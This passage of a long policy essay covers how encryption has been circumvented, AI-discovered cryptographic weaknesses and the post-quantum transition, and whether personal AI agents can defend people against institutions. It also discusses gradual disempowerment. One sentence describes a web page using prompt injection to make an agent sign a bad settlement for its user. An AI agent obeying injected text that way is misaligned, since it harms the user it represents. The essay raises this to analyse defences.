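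The US government had also tried to permit strong encryption while keeping the ability to decrypt it. In 1993, the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of the key. The chip attached a data field to each call so that investigators could identify the right key. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T found that only a 16-bit checksum protected this field. After about 65,000 tries, a user could expect to produce a fake field that the chip accepted, and could then make encrypted calls that the government couldn't decrypt. Few customers wanted the chip anyway, and the plan had failed by 1996.

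Winning these arguments did little at first for people who weren't experts. In a 1999 usability test by Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar, only four of 12 participants could correctly sign and encrypt an email with PGP in 90 minutes. Most people got strong encryption when companies turned it on for them. In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones so that even Apple couldn't read most of the data on a locked phone. In 2016 WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, for more than a billion people. WhatsApp used a protocol that the makers of Signal, a free messaging app, had published. Default settings probably did more for ordinary people than any advance in mathematics after the 1970s, because PGP had offered similar secrecy for 25 years and very few had used it.

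### Ways around the encryption

However long the key is, an institution that can't break a message's encryption may still be able to read the message on the sender's or recipient's phone, learn enough from who sent it, or make a company keep a copy of the key.

Spyware reads messages on the device after the app has decrypted them. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, could infect some phones without the owner touching anything. In May 2025 an American jury ordered NSO to pay about $168 million over attacks on some 1,400 WhatsApp users. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again, though the order didn't bind NSO's competitors. Governments have mostly used spyware on selected people, because working exploits are expensive and each use risks exposing the flaw. AI could weaken this limit by making exploits cheaper. GLM-5.3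 built its Firefox exploits for about $1,000 of compute per version.

Police who seize a phone can try to guess its short passcode instead of its long encryption key. Companies such as Cellebrite sell tools that try to get past the limit on wrong guesses. The results depend on the phone's model and on whether the owner has unlocked it since it last restarted. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help open a dead gunman's iPhone, then withdrew the request after paying someone else to open it. Police can also pressure the owner. Under British law, a person who refuses a lawful demand for a key can go to prison for up to two years, or five in cases involving national security or child abuse. American courts disagree about whether a suspect must reveal a passcode.

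Metadata, the information about who contacted whom and when, usually remains visible to the service that delivers the message. Meta can't read a WhatsApp message, but it can see which accounts exchange messages. Signal keeps little more than the dates an account was created and last connected, though far fewer people use it. If the policyholder rings a cancer clinic three times and then a lawyer, anyone with the call records can infer a good deal without knowing what she said.

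An agency can also weaken a standard before anyone uses it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method for generating the random numbers that keys depend on. Cryptographers therefore suspected other standards the agency had contributed to, including a set of elliptic curves published in 2000. In *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, Cook (2026) considers the curves cleared of suspicion after work by Anthropic researchers in October.

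### Apple and the British government

Governments can also compel a company to keep access to its users' data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud storage, keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple can't read the stored files even if a court orders it to. After the British government gave Apple a secret notice demanding continued access, Apple withdrew the setting from British users in February 2025. Their storage is still encrypted, but Apple holds the keys to much of it and can be made to hand over the contents.

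Britain later narrowed its demand to UK users, and Apple challenged the new version (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). On 19 November 2026, the tribunal hearing the case confirmed for the first time that a notice existed. It hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing is due in the first half of 2027 (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

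The government argues that online storage should be no different from a criminal's home or car, which a judge can authorise the police to search, and that elected governments should decide such matters rather than technology companies. The objection is that a company can't keep access only to criminals' files. It has to hold keys to everyone's files in case the police ask for some, and a thief or a hostile government might steal those keys.

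### Scanning in the European Union

Software can also check messages for illegal material before encrypting them, a practice called client-side scanning. The encryption stays just as strong, but the content is no longer private from whoever controls the scanner. The European Commission's 2022 proposal against child sexual abuse material, which critics call Chat Control, covered encrypted messages. Negotiators provisionally removed these from the proposal, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Temporary rules let companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028. Google, Meta and Microsoft are among those that do.

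The exclusion of encrypted messages may not last. A leaked proposal from Ireland, which currently chairs the talks for EU governments, would remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the voluntary rules. The German bar association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. Reuter (2026) writes in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the European Parliament wants mandatory scanning orders aimed at suspects, and that the talks are supposed to end on 8 December, though agreement is far from certain. Patrick Breyer, a campaigner and former member of parliament, writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning.

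Supporters of scanning have a serious aim, since messages can contain the only evidence that an adult is abusing a child. But once every phone has a scanner, a later government could change what it looks for, and users would have trouble finding out.

### The weaknesses found in December 2026

The methods described so far do not attack the mathematics behind encryption. On 5 December 2026, in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company's researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptography that internet security relies on. These weaknesses are as old as the algorithms, because they lie in the mathematics itself. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and three US agencies had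 reached much the same view in a statement that the NSA published on 2 December.

Outsiders have tried to work out which systems are affected. On 2 December the NSA also told operators of secret and military networks to look for certain algorithms, and its list included most elliptic curves but not the larger curve P-384 or RSA. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Hurst is less sure, because the agency already preferred P-384 and long RSA keys in its older guidance and could have issued the same list without a new attack. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports that a reliable source told him one common 256-bit curve, P-256, was broken. Cryptographers call a system broken when it is weaker than they believed, even if nobody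 can yet read a message encrypted with it.

Ordinary people rely on curves like these. Wang (2026) notes in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that Curve25519, another 256-bit curve, has long been a default in Signal, WhatsApp and major browsers.

### Compute spent on mathematics

Doubling the budget for guessing lets an attacker break a key just one bit longer, and the work on one key doesn't help with the next. Research into the mathematics behind the encryption may produce nothing for years and then weaken every key of the same type at once. An attacker who funds that research is like the insurer that develops one strategy and reuses it on every customer, except that a mathematical discovery can be worth far more.

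Cook describes an unconfirmed rumour that illustrates the difference. The best known attack on an N-bit elliptic-curve key took about 2^(N/2) steps, so a 256-bit curve gave 128 bits of security. In the rumour, a new method needs only about 2^(N/3). That would leave 85 bits and cut the attacker's work by a factor of

2^128 / 2^85.3 ≈ 7 trillion.

Hardware growing 3.3 times a year would take about 25 years to give an attacker the same advantage. A machine that performed 10^18 steps a second would need about a year and a half per key, instead of 10^13 years. Cook roughly estimates the cost at $100 million, with a range of $10 million to $1 billion. Nobody would spend that on the policyholder's medical notes. A government might spend it on a key that protects a bank or another state's embassy, but less readily on a private chat, because apps such as Signal change keys constantly, so one broken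 key would reveal little.

Whether users can respond with longer keys depends on what kind of shortcut the attacker has found.

| Attack on an N-bit curve | Steps for 256 bits | Steps for 384 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best method known before, about 2^(N/2) | 2^128 | 2^192 |
| Rumoured method, about 2^(N/3) | 2^85 | 2^128 |
| Invented efficient method, N^3 | 17 million | 57 million |

A 384-bit key would be enough to restore the security people thought they had if attackers were using the rumoured method. It would only triple the work of an attacker using the efficient method, which is too little to help, so users would need encryption based on different mathematics. A large enough quantum computer would threaten both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography in the same way as the efficient method.

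Individuals can't finance mathematical research on this scale, so they depend on others to find weaknesses first and tell them. Public research has mostly served them well, because cryptographers who attack ciphers usually publish their results. But an agency that finds a weakness can keep it secret and use it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses now disclosed. Only people with access to classified information can say. If it did, its silence deprived everyone else of years in which to plan a replacement.

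### The move to post-quantum standards

The replacement already exists because of concern about quantum computers. In 2024 the US standards body NIST published ML-KEM, a method for two devices to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a method for digital signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. They still place very little burden on users. At a common setting, ML-KEM adds about two kilobytes to the start of a connection. Signal and Apple's iMessage already combine a post-quantum method with an elliptic-curve method, so an attacker has to break both to read the messages.

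Anthropic and OpenAI report that the weaknesses they found don't affect the NIST standards. They have moved up the transition of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined them in backing a faster transition. Soghoian says NIST plans to announce a more aggressive schedule for retiring the older systems, and he worries that a rushed change could take important services offline.

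Most people will get the new methods through automatic updates, but old phones, routers and clinic servers that no longer receive updates probably won't. Updates also can't protect messages an attacker has already recorded. If someone copied the policyholder's encrypted messages in 2020 and an attack that needs little compute arrives in 2030, they can read those messages then, whatever software the policyholder is using.

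The new standards may not be safer against AI. Schneier was surprised by the NSA's advice because cryptographers have studied the post-quantum methods for less time, which might leave more for AI to find. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped to weaken HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, and had found a better attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds. Neither result affected systems in use. Valsorda takes some comfort from a purely theoretical result about lattices that Anthropic published on 30 November, since the AI companies are evidently attacking the new standards and that was the best they had found.

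Willison (2026) quotes a July passage in which the cryptographer Matthew Green says there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world is choosing new ones anyway. Green makes an exception if AI undermines all the hard problems, or if we live in "Minicrypt", the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world where symmetric encryption works but public-key encryption doesn't. In that world, the policyholder could still encrypt her notes, but she couldn't set up a private channel with a lawyer she found online unless they had first exchanged a key some other way.

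Keeping the discoveries secret may not help for long. Schneier reports that OpenAI has told its researchers to stop work on breaking cryptography. He expects the benefit to last a few months, until open-weight models catch up. AISI and Epoch AI found a similar lag, four to seven months, in open-weight models' cyber skills.

### Ad blocking and spam filtering

People also protect themselves with software that doesn't rely on a hard mathematical problem. An ad blocker checks what a web page loads against lists of known advertising addresses and patterns that volunteers maintain. When advertisers change the addresses, or some websites won't load until the visitor turns the blocker off, the volunteers update the lists.

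A browser's owner can also weaken or disable ad blockers. Google makes most of its money from advertising and also makes Chrome, the most popular browser. Google replaced the Chrome feature that the strongest blockers relied on, and in 2025 Chrome disabled uBlock Origin, one of the most widely used. Google argued that the new design was safer and faster. Users could still install a weaker version or switch to Firefox, but better filter lists could not have kept uBlock Origin working in Chrome.

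Spam filters have needed updating for just as long. *A Plan for Spam*, a 2002 essay by the programmer Paul Graham, popularised filters that learned from a user's own mail which words suggested spam. Spammers responded with misspellings, text inside images and paragraphs of ordinary prose. If a filter missed 1% of spam and, without updates, that share doubled every month as spammers adapted, it would miss 64% after six months. By contrast, a file encrypted with AES in 2002 has needed no maintenance.

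Yet spam filters still work well, and ad blockers still block most ads. Large email providers can spot a new trick in a few accounts and protect all the others within minutes, and they have a commercial reason to do so, because customers would switch providers if their inboxes filled with spam. Protection that needs constant updates can therefore last for decades if someone has a lasting reason to provide them. Personal agents will probably need such updates far more than encryption does, since a company that loses disputes to one generation of agents can change its forms, tactics or AI.

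### Conditions for lasting protection

Encryption's success suggests several conditions for lasting protection. An agent doing ordinary work, such as the insurance appeal, fully meets few of them.

| Condition | Encryption | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|
| A little more effort by the user costs the opponent vastly more | Yes, unless somebody finds an efficient shortcut | Rarely, since the insurer can use AI to answer each letter |
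| It works without the opponent's consent | Yes | No, the insurer has to accept and decide the appeal |
| The user holds the secret | Yes, if it is end-to-end | Only if the agent runs at home or in a private computing system |
| Outsiders can test it | Yes, for published designs | Partly, since tests can't cover every situation |
| Everyone gets it by default | Increasingly | Not yet, and better agents cost more |
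| Powerful organisations need the same protection | Yes | Only partly |
| Suppliers can replace a broken part | Yes, but slowly in old equipment | Yes, but the opponent can upgrade too |

The need for consent is probably the hardest obstacle to get around. Two friends can encrypt their messages without the consent of a government that wants to read them, but the policyholder needs the insurer to agree to pay the $2,000.

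Much of encryption's political strength comes from the fact that powerful institutions need it too. Banks, armies and software companies rely on the same ciphers as private citizens, so a government that weakens them for everyone also harms organisations it wants to protect. The Clipper chip and the export limits on encryption failed partly for this reason. Personal AI agents have less of this protection. Companies want agents too, but Amazon can block its customers' agents without harming its own. Powerful buyers might help if they also wanted open access for their agents, but a large company could negotiate access only for itself.

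Ciphers are also easier to test than agents, though testing them isn't always simple. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green points out that anybody can check a full attack, like the one on a weaker version of HAWK, by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the key. A modest speed-up, like the one against AES, may need a formal proof and experts to confirm that it proves the right thing. An agent's loyalty is harder to check than either attack because it has no single test like recovering a key.

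### Private computation and signed credentials

Some parts of an agent's work can still use cryptography directly. Private computation, for example, lets an agent run on a distant computer without the computer's owner seeing the user's data. In fully homomorphic encryption, the computer calculates on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer that only the user can open. The protection is mathematical, so the owner can't overcome it by adding processors. But the method is extremely slow for large models. If it made the policyholder's $1.20 appeal 10,000 times as expensive, the appeal would cost $12,000.

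Confidential computing takes much less computation. A protected area of the chip keeps the data encrypted in memory, and the chip sends the user a signed statement of which program it is running. Apple uses related ideas in Private Cloud Compute, its system for AI requests too large for a phone, and lets outside researchers inspect the software. An agent could use a large model this way without giving the model's provider a readable record of the user's health and debts. But the user has to trust the chip's maker and design. In 2025, researchers extracted secrets from such protected areas with equipment that cost less than $1,000, though they needed physical access to the machine. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a curious provider than against a determined attacker inside the data centre. A court could also still order the provider to change the service.

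Digital signatures would suit the signed document that Anthropic has explored, in which a user confirms what an agent may do. The policyholder would use her private key to sign a statement that, until 31 March, her agent may request her records and accept a settlement for her. The insurer could check her signature with her public key in a fraction of a second. If the signature system is sound, a larger budget alone wouldn't enable anyone to forge her signature. Since the December findings may affect some widely used signatures, new credentials should use a post-quantum method.

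Signatures could also protect the evidence. If the clinic signs the scan results and the insurer signs each letter it sends, neither can later alter a document without the policyholder's agent noticing. An agent on a cheap home computer can check these signatures as reliably as the best model in a data centre. More advanced credentials let people prove one fact, such as being over 18 or holding a valid policy, without revealing anything else.

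But a valid signature doesn't make the agent's decision a good one. A web page could use prompt injection to make the agent sign a bad settlement, and the signature would help the insurer enforce it. The policyholder would be safer if her private key stayed on a separate device that showed her the amount and asked her to confirm. Even then, the insurer could verify that the clinic's records are genuine and still refuse to pay for the scan.

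## What power do institutions hold that a personal agent cannot match?

AI safety researcher Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and states could still gain power at people's expense even if everybody had a capable and perfectly loyal agent. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. It could happen without a sudden takeover by a hostile AI. Companies and ministries would adopt AI one decision at a time because it worked better, until they could run without most people and had little reason to listen to them. Kulveit and several colleagues introduced the idea in a longer paper in early 2025.

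### Would institutions gain more from AI than people?

Corporations and states pursue goals, as individuals do. For illustration, Kulveit supposes that people hold 60% of the world's agency, roughly the ability to get things done, and that corporations and states hold 20% each. People's share would grow if only they got AI, but institutions will have it too, and whoever spends more on compute will have a more powerful AI representative.

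Suppose agents double what individuals can achieve, while AI makes institutions five times as effective. Individuals' share would fall to

(60 × 2) / (60 × 2 + 40 × 5) = 37.5%.

People would achieve twice as much as before but still lose ground to institutions. That would matter most where people need to keep up with rivals, such as in an election or a bidding war for a house. If AI helped both sides equally, the share would stay at 60%, so Kulveit's argument depends on institutions gaining more from AI than people do.

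Companies now rely on human brains, as their customers do, so a clever customer can outwit a company whose response is only as good as the best employee on the case. Kulveit expects AI to change this, with a cheap personal model losing to a company's best model running with as much inference as it can use. He admits that this isn't certain, and his research group had to scale its bargaining experiments down to almost nothing for lack of funding. In other researchers' experiments, weaker agents usually got worse deals, as he would expect, but only somewhat worse.

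AI may also suit companies better than it suits people. A company spreads its thinking across many employees, who lose information and wait for each other's decisions, and AI could remove much of that loss and delay. A person's brain already runs that person well, and an agent first has to learn what its user wants. Kulveit bets that "it is easier to upload Google, than to upload you". Project Swap gives this some support, since its agents had only a rough idea of their users' tastes after a short chat.

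However, few people outwit companies now, and most patients don't appeal when an insurer refuses to pay. The change would hurt people who are already good at arguing, as well as journalists and campaigners, who often have little besides their wits to use against an institution.

Kulveit also expects institutions to coordinate better than personal agents. Even if the law limited companies to models no better than their customers', a company could run thousands of copies that shared one goal and one set of files, while each customer's agent served a different person. Duvenaud, who co-wrote the longer paper, similarly argues that even fully aligned personal representatives won't necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour. A commenter on *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* replied that agents whose users share values could coordinate much better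 than human negotiators do, so companies wouldn't be the only ones with this advantage.

Kulveit concludes that people need something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens. He still hopes that personal representatives help at the margin, and prefers a world with them to one where only companies and states have good representation.

### Power that doesn't come from reasoning

Even if the policyholder's agent were cleverer than everyone at the insurer and cost nothing to run, the insurer would still hold several kinds of power that don't depend on winning an argument.

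The most obvious power is ownership. A landlord can refuse to renew a lease even if the tenant's agent has the better argument. The agent can look for another flat and help its user save, but it can't turn somebody with no savings into an owner. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that some people would keep a large income from capital even if wages disappeared, but they would be a small fraction of humanity. Equally capable agents for everyone might not close this gap. Another commenter on Kulveit's essay cites Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which argues that larger fortunes tend to earn higher returns. If $10,000 grows at 4% a year and $10 million at 7%, the larger fortune goes from 1,000 times the smaller one to about 2,350 times in 30 years.

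Governments can use force, which works faster than any appeal. If police seize a phone or a border guard turns a traveller away, a personal agent can explain the person's rights, contact a lawyer and later help with a complaint, but it can't stop the officer or guard. Until now, governments have needed many people to use force on their behalf, and some of those people have refused to fire on a crowd or arrest their neighbours. Robots and AI systems built to obey would remove that check, and no personal agent could replace it.

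Institutions also write many of the rules. An agent can find an exception in an insurance policy or draft an objection to a proposed law, but changing the policy takes the insurer's consent, and changing the law takes enough votes. Institutions also control infrastructure such as payment networks and cloud servers, so they can cut an agent off, as Amazon did with Muse. An agent could prepare by keeping copies of its user's records and having a second provider ready, but this helps only if another provider exists.

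### When institutions need people less

People have some power over institutions because institutions need them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten an institution's hold on power by voting or rebelling. If AI does most of the work, the first reason weakens, and Drago and Laine call the result the intelligence curse.

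Automation could weaken a state's financial incentive to fund schooling. In a hypothetical example, a state spends $150,000 on a child's education, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $800,000. If the state taxes a quarter of that, it gets back $200,000 and gains $50,000. If automation reduces the increase in earnings to $200,000, the state gets back only $50,000 and loses $100,000. Parents would still want teachers, as Drago and Laine point out, but the state would no longer have a financial reason to pay for them.

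Drago and Laine's precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and therefore depends less on its people's work. Such states often neglect their citizens, but not always. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers' policies reflect the threats they see to their own survival. That makes people's ability to threaten a ruler's power a very important reason to look after them where the ruler no longer needs their work.

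Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil can run out, and people have to pump it, but AI keeps improving and could eventually replace officials and soldiers as well as workers.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi doubts that taxes matter so much, and recalls Mitt Romney's remark about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote. But Zvi thinks that people have little influence even now, and that some of it comes from being able to stop working. If so, the danger remains, because a strike achieves little when the employer no longer needs the workers.

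Another objection is that people would see this coming. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues' longer paper and a similar scenario for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback loops that only make things worse. Jedlička compares the expected arrival of powerful AI to a bank run, where customers change what happens by acting on what they expect. People who expect to lose their jobs might organise, vote for restrictions or refuse to use AI long before it can replace them, and the conflict could be severe.

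This makes a quiet, uninterrupted decline less likely, but we can't infer from it who would win the conflict. The public's chances would be better early on, while strikes still hurt.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, is more optimistic about agents. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, he doubts that these threats would cause huge numbers of deaths, and his view implies that aligned representatives would mostly solve the problem by helping people use the power they have now. This seems right for people with savings and a secure vote. It is harder to see what an agent could do for a warehouse worker who has been replaced by robots and has no savings, since a vote is almost all that worker has left to bargain with.

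Drago and Laine suggest that an agent closely aligned to one person could earn income by selling that person's taste, judgement and local knowledge. The state would tax the income and so have a reason to care about the person again. This might work for some time for a plumber who knows every old boiler in town, but not for a translator whose whole skill is already in the model. Price could also be an obstacle. Drago and Laine warn of a period in which an AI worker costs about $20,000 a year, which is cheap for a company that wants to replace an employee but expensive for the employee.

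### Can agents help people act together?

A single customer's threat to leave, like a single vote, has little influence. If an insurer makes $500 a year from each customer, it can ignore one who complains, but 50,000 customers ready to leave together put $25 million a year at risk. The hard part has always been finding those customers and getting them to agree.

Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, imagines agents as faithful representatives that can cheaply mobilise people, negotiate for them and verify what others have done. Take a group claim over the wrongly charged $40 service fee. If the case costs F to bring and wins with probability p, and each of n members has a claim of v and spends j on joining, the members gain on average if

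p × v > j + F / n.

With F at $500,000 and an even chance of success, the table shows how many people the group needs.

| Cost of joining, per person | Members needed for the case to pay |
|---|---|
| $40 (two hours of a customer's time) | Nobody gains, however many join |
| $10 | More than 50,000 |
| $1 | More than about 26,300 |

An agent could check its user's old bills, find the fee and ask for approval to join, which might bring the cost down to a dollar.

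Mass claims have worked against a large company before, though lawyers organised them rather than agents. Amazon's terms used to require customers to take disputes to private arbitration one by one, with Amazon paying most of the fees. Lawyers filed more than 75,000 claims for owners of its Echo speakers. Amazon faced tens of millions of dollars in fees before anyone had decided a claim, and in 2021 it dropped the arbitration requirement. The customers succeeded because each claim cost Amazon far more than it cost them. Other companies learned from this. Ticketmaster moved to an arbitration system in which a few test cases could determine many others, but a federal appeals court refused to enforce its terms in 2024.

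In 2012 the British consumer organisation Which? invited households to bargain together for a cheaper energy tariff. More than 280,000 signed up, but only about 37,000 switched. The offer didn't suit every household, but many others probably never got round to switching, and agents could help with that.

Agents that are perfectly loyal to their users can hinder collective action. Suppose a campaign for a new law would save every customer $100, and its organisers ask each of them for $5. One more contribution hardly changes the chance of success, so an agent that aims only to save its user money would keep the $5 and leave others to pay. If every agent does this, the campaign fails. Agents could instead promise the $5 only if 100,000 others do the same. This protects contributors from wasting their money, but some agents would still wait for others to make up the 100,000. Users would have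 to tell their agents that they want to contribute their share.

Some of the insurer's customers want faster payment and others want lower premiums, so the insurer can also divide them by offering one group what it wants. AI can help people find common ground. In a 2024 *Science* study, Google DeepMind researchers had an AI mediator draft statements for groups of people in the UK who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, though agreeing on a statement is easier than dividing money.

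Krier proposes that agents use money to bargain over commercial matters such as delivery routes, while each person gets an equal vote on matters such as a neighbourhood's character. This would stop richer residents from buying the result of those votes, as long as somebody could enforce the boundary between the two kinds of decision.

Competition law may forbid some of this cooperation. Consumers who jointly ask for a discount usually run little risk, but people who sell their services as independent businesses can look like a cartel. In 1983, about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, DC, refused to take new cases until the city raised their pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was illegal price-fixing. American law protects employees who bargain through a union, but generally not independent contractors. Thousands of freelance drivers could therefore be breaking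 the law if their agents agreed on a minimum fare. In 2022, the European Commission took a more lenient approach and issued guidelines that let many self-employed people who work alone bargain together over their working conditions.

In political organising, Sharp and colleagues expect agents to help grassroots groups draft policy proposals and run campaigns, but also expect richer groups to overwhelm public consultations with swarms of agents. Fake comments flooded consultations even before capable agents existed. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of these, and one college student produced 7.7 million using invented names. Officials who have seen this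 may be less likely to trust large numbers of genuine comments.

Drago and Laine suggest human verification, for example with anonymous tokens based on a body scan, so that each comment comes from a different real person. That would have stopped the student. But people can sell or lend a token, and anyone who refuses the scan would be unable to comment.

A coalition is also fragile if most of its members rent their agents from one company. The provider could see their plans, and a change to its model or terms could stop thousands of agents from acting on the same day. If the campaign were against Meta and most of its supporters used Meta's Muse, their opponent would be carrying their messages. Using several providers would reduce this risk. Some members could also run the coordinating software on open-weight models, though their agents would be weaker.

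### Public compute and a guaranteed agent

Governments could provide some of the compute that individuals lack. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. It can supply about 48 million chip-hours a year, or 41 minutes for each person in the country. If it worked only on disputes and spent 7.5 chip-hours on each, the amount that the policyholder's monthly subscription buys, it could handle about 6.4 million a year. But Britain built the machine for research and would have to give up that research to use it this way.

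A government also needs a model that it can run. Switzerland's public universities and supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025, with openly available weights and up to 70 billion parameters, but it was well behind the leading models of the time. A public service could download a stronger open-weight model from a company, but would then depend on that company for the next one.

Sharp and colleagues discuss a more ambitious idea, universal basic agency. It treats access to an agent as a primary good, the philosopher John Rawls's term for something people need whatever they want from life. Everyone would have a right to an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people could afford better ones or more of them. A government could supply agents directly or subsidise private services.

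Buying a $20 monthly subscription for each of 340 million Americans would cost about $82 billion a year. Buying a single month only when someone has a serious dispute would cost $680 million a year if one person in ten had such a dispute annually. The single month would cover a policyholder's appeal, but not the constant price comparison or fraud protection that a permanent agent could provide.

A basic agent could keep filling in benefits forms for years, but it would get worse deals as companies upgraded their own agents, so the guaranteed standard would have to rise over time. A law could, for instance, require the public agent to be no more than six months behind the best model on sale. That would be expensive during a compute shortage.

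Sharp and colleagues warn that guaranteeing access through one provider could lock everyone in and weaken competition. Vouchers would let people choose their provider, though that provider could still earn money from sellers. The government could limit vouchers to providers that accept a duty of loyalty.

### Public defenders and limits on institutions

Some public services give people legal powers that a personal agent doesn't have. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1963, American states have had to provide a lawyer to anyone who faces serious criminal charges and can't afford one. A public defender can demand evidence from the prosecution and question witnesses in court, so giving defenders strong AI would combine better reasoning with those legal powers.

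Public defenders need AI's help. An American standard from 1973 allows each defender 150 felony cases a year. A 2023 study by RAND, the National Center for State Courts and others concluded that even a low-level felony takes an average of 35 hours. At that rate, 150 cases would take 5,250 hours, but a full-time lawyer works about 2,080 hours a year. AI would have to do more than 60% of the work for a defender to meet the old standard. It might handle much of the reading and the review of police video, but clients still need a person to talk to and to represent them in court. If prosecutors use AI to bring more cases, defenders could end up as overworked as before.

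The policyholder has no similar right because her dispute is civil. A public advocate for insurance disputes could help her by demanding the insurer's records, comparing thousands of refusals and asking a regulator for penalties. A customer's own agent would see only that customer's case and could not compel the insurer to disclose others.

Governments can also limit what institutions do with AI. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, so insurers can't leave a refusal entirely to software. Policyholders therefore still have a human to persuade, a chance Kulveit fears people will lose. But this only helps if the human reads the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after a computer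 system picked out the claims. Cigna disputed the report. Doctors would find it harder to refuse a claim in a second if they had to give specific reasons for each refusal, though AI could write those reasons too.

Drago and Laine would also bar AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. This would keep people at the top of companies but wouldn't do much for everybody else, since a board of five humans could still replace the entire workforce with AI.

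Sharp and colleagues argue that capping how powerful an institution's agents may be could hold back useful innovation, and that forcing companies to share compute could take it from projects that benefit everyone. Some rules avoid these problems by changing what happens during a dispute. For example, if an insurer had to pay for a disputed scan first and could recover the money only by winning the case, it would gain nothing from delay, however much AI it had.

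### What if the opponent is the state?

All these remedies rely on governments, which are among the institutions that people need protection from. Kulveit wants a state that empowers its citizens, but *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that states will become less responsive to their citizens as they need them less. A government that supplied everybody's agent could read what people told it. It could also require the agent to put the law ahead of its user, a reasonable-sounding rule that would let the government control the agent by changing the law. People challenging a benefits decision or a deportation would have the most to fear.

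Krier, who generally prefers private bargaining to regulation, acknowledges a related problem that the economist Daron Acemoglu has described. People with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later, because no higher authority can enforce the promise. Citizens' agents could negotiate a good agreement with a government and have no way to make the government keep it.

One reader of Kulveit's essay proposed that the government run an equally powerful AI for each citizen, adjusted to that person's values, and have these AIs debate in a parliament. The government would have to ban other AI representatives so that nobody could buy a better one. This would remove the inequality between citizens, but whoever ran the system could change every representative at once. Drago and Laine distrust any plan that gives one authority so much control, and recall that the Soviet state took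 power on the promise that it would wither away.

But different parts of a state can act against each other. The government pays public defenders to oppose its own prosecutors. A federal court ruled against the Pentagon in one of Anthropic's two cases, although another court upheld the designation. A public agent service could likewise have its own budget and an independent board, and let users move to a private provider or a home computer. These protections aren't completely secure, since a legislature can cut the service's budget, as has happened to many public defenders.

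Agents could also help citizens watch the state. Drago and Laine suggest a platform where AI collects information about which companies lobbied for a bill and what changes they probably wanted. Journalists do this now for a few important bills, and AI could do it for all of them. Publicity works only if officials have a reason to fear it, such as an election they might lose.

The experience of oil states suggests that the timing of these protections matters. Drago and Laine cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil. Its government invested the income in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian, though many experts doubt that other countries could easily copy it.
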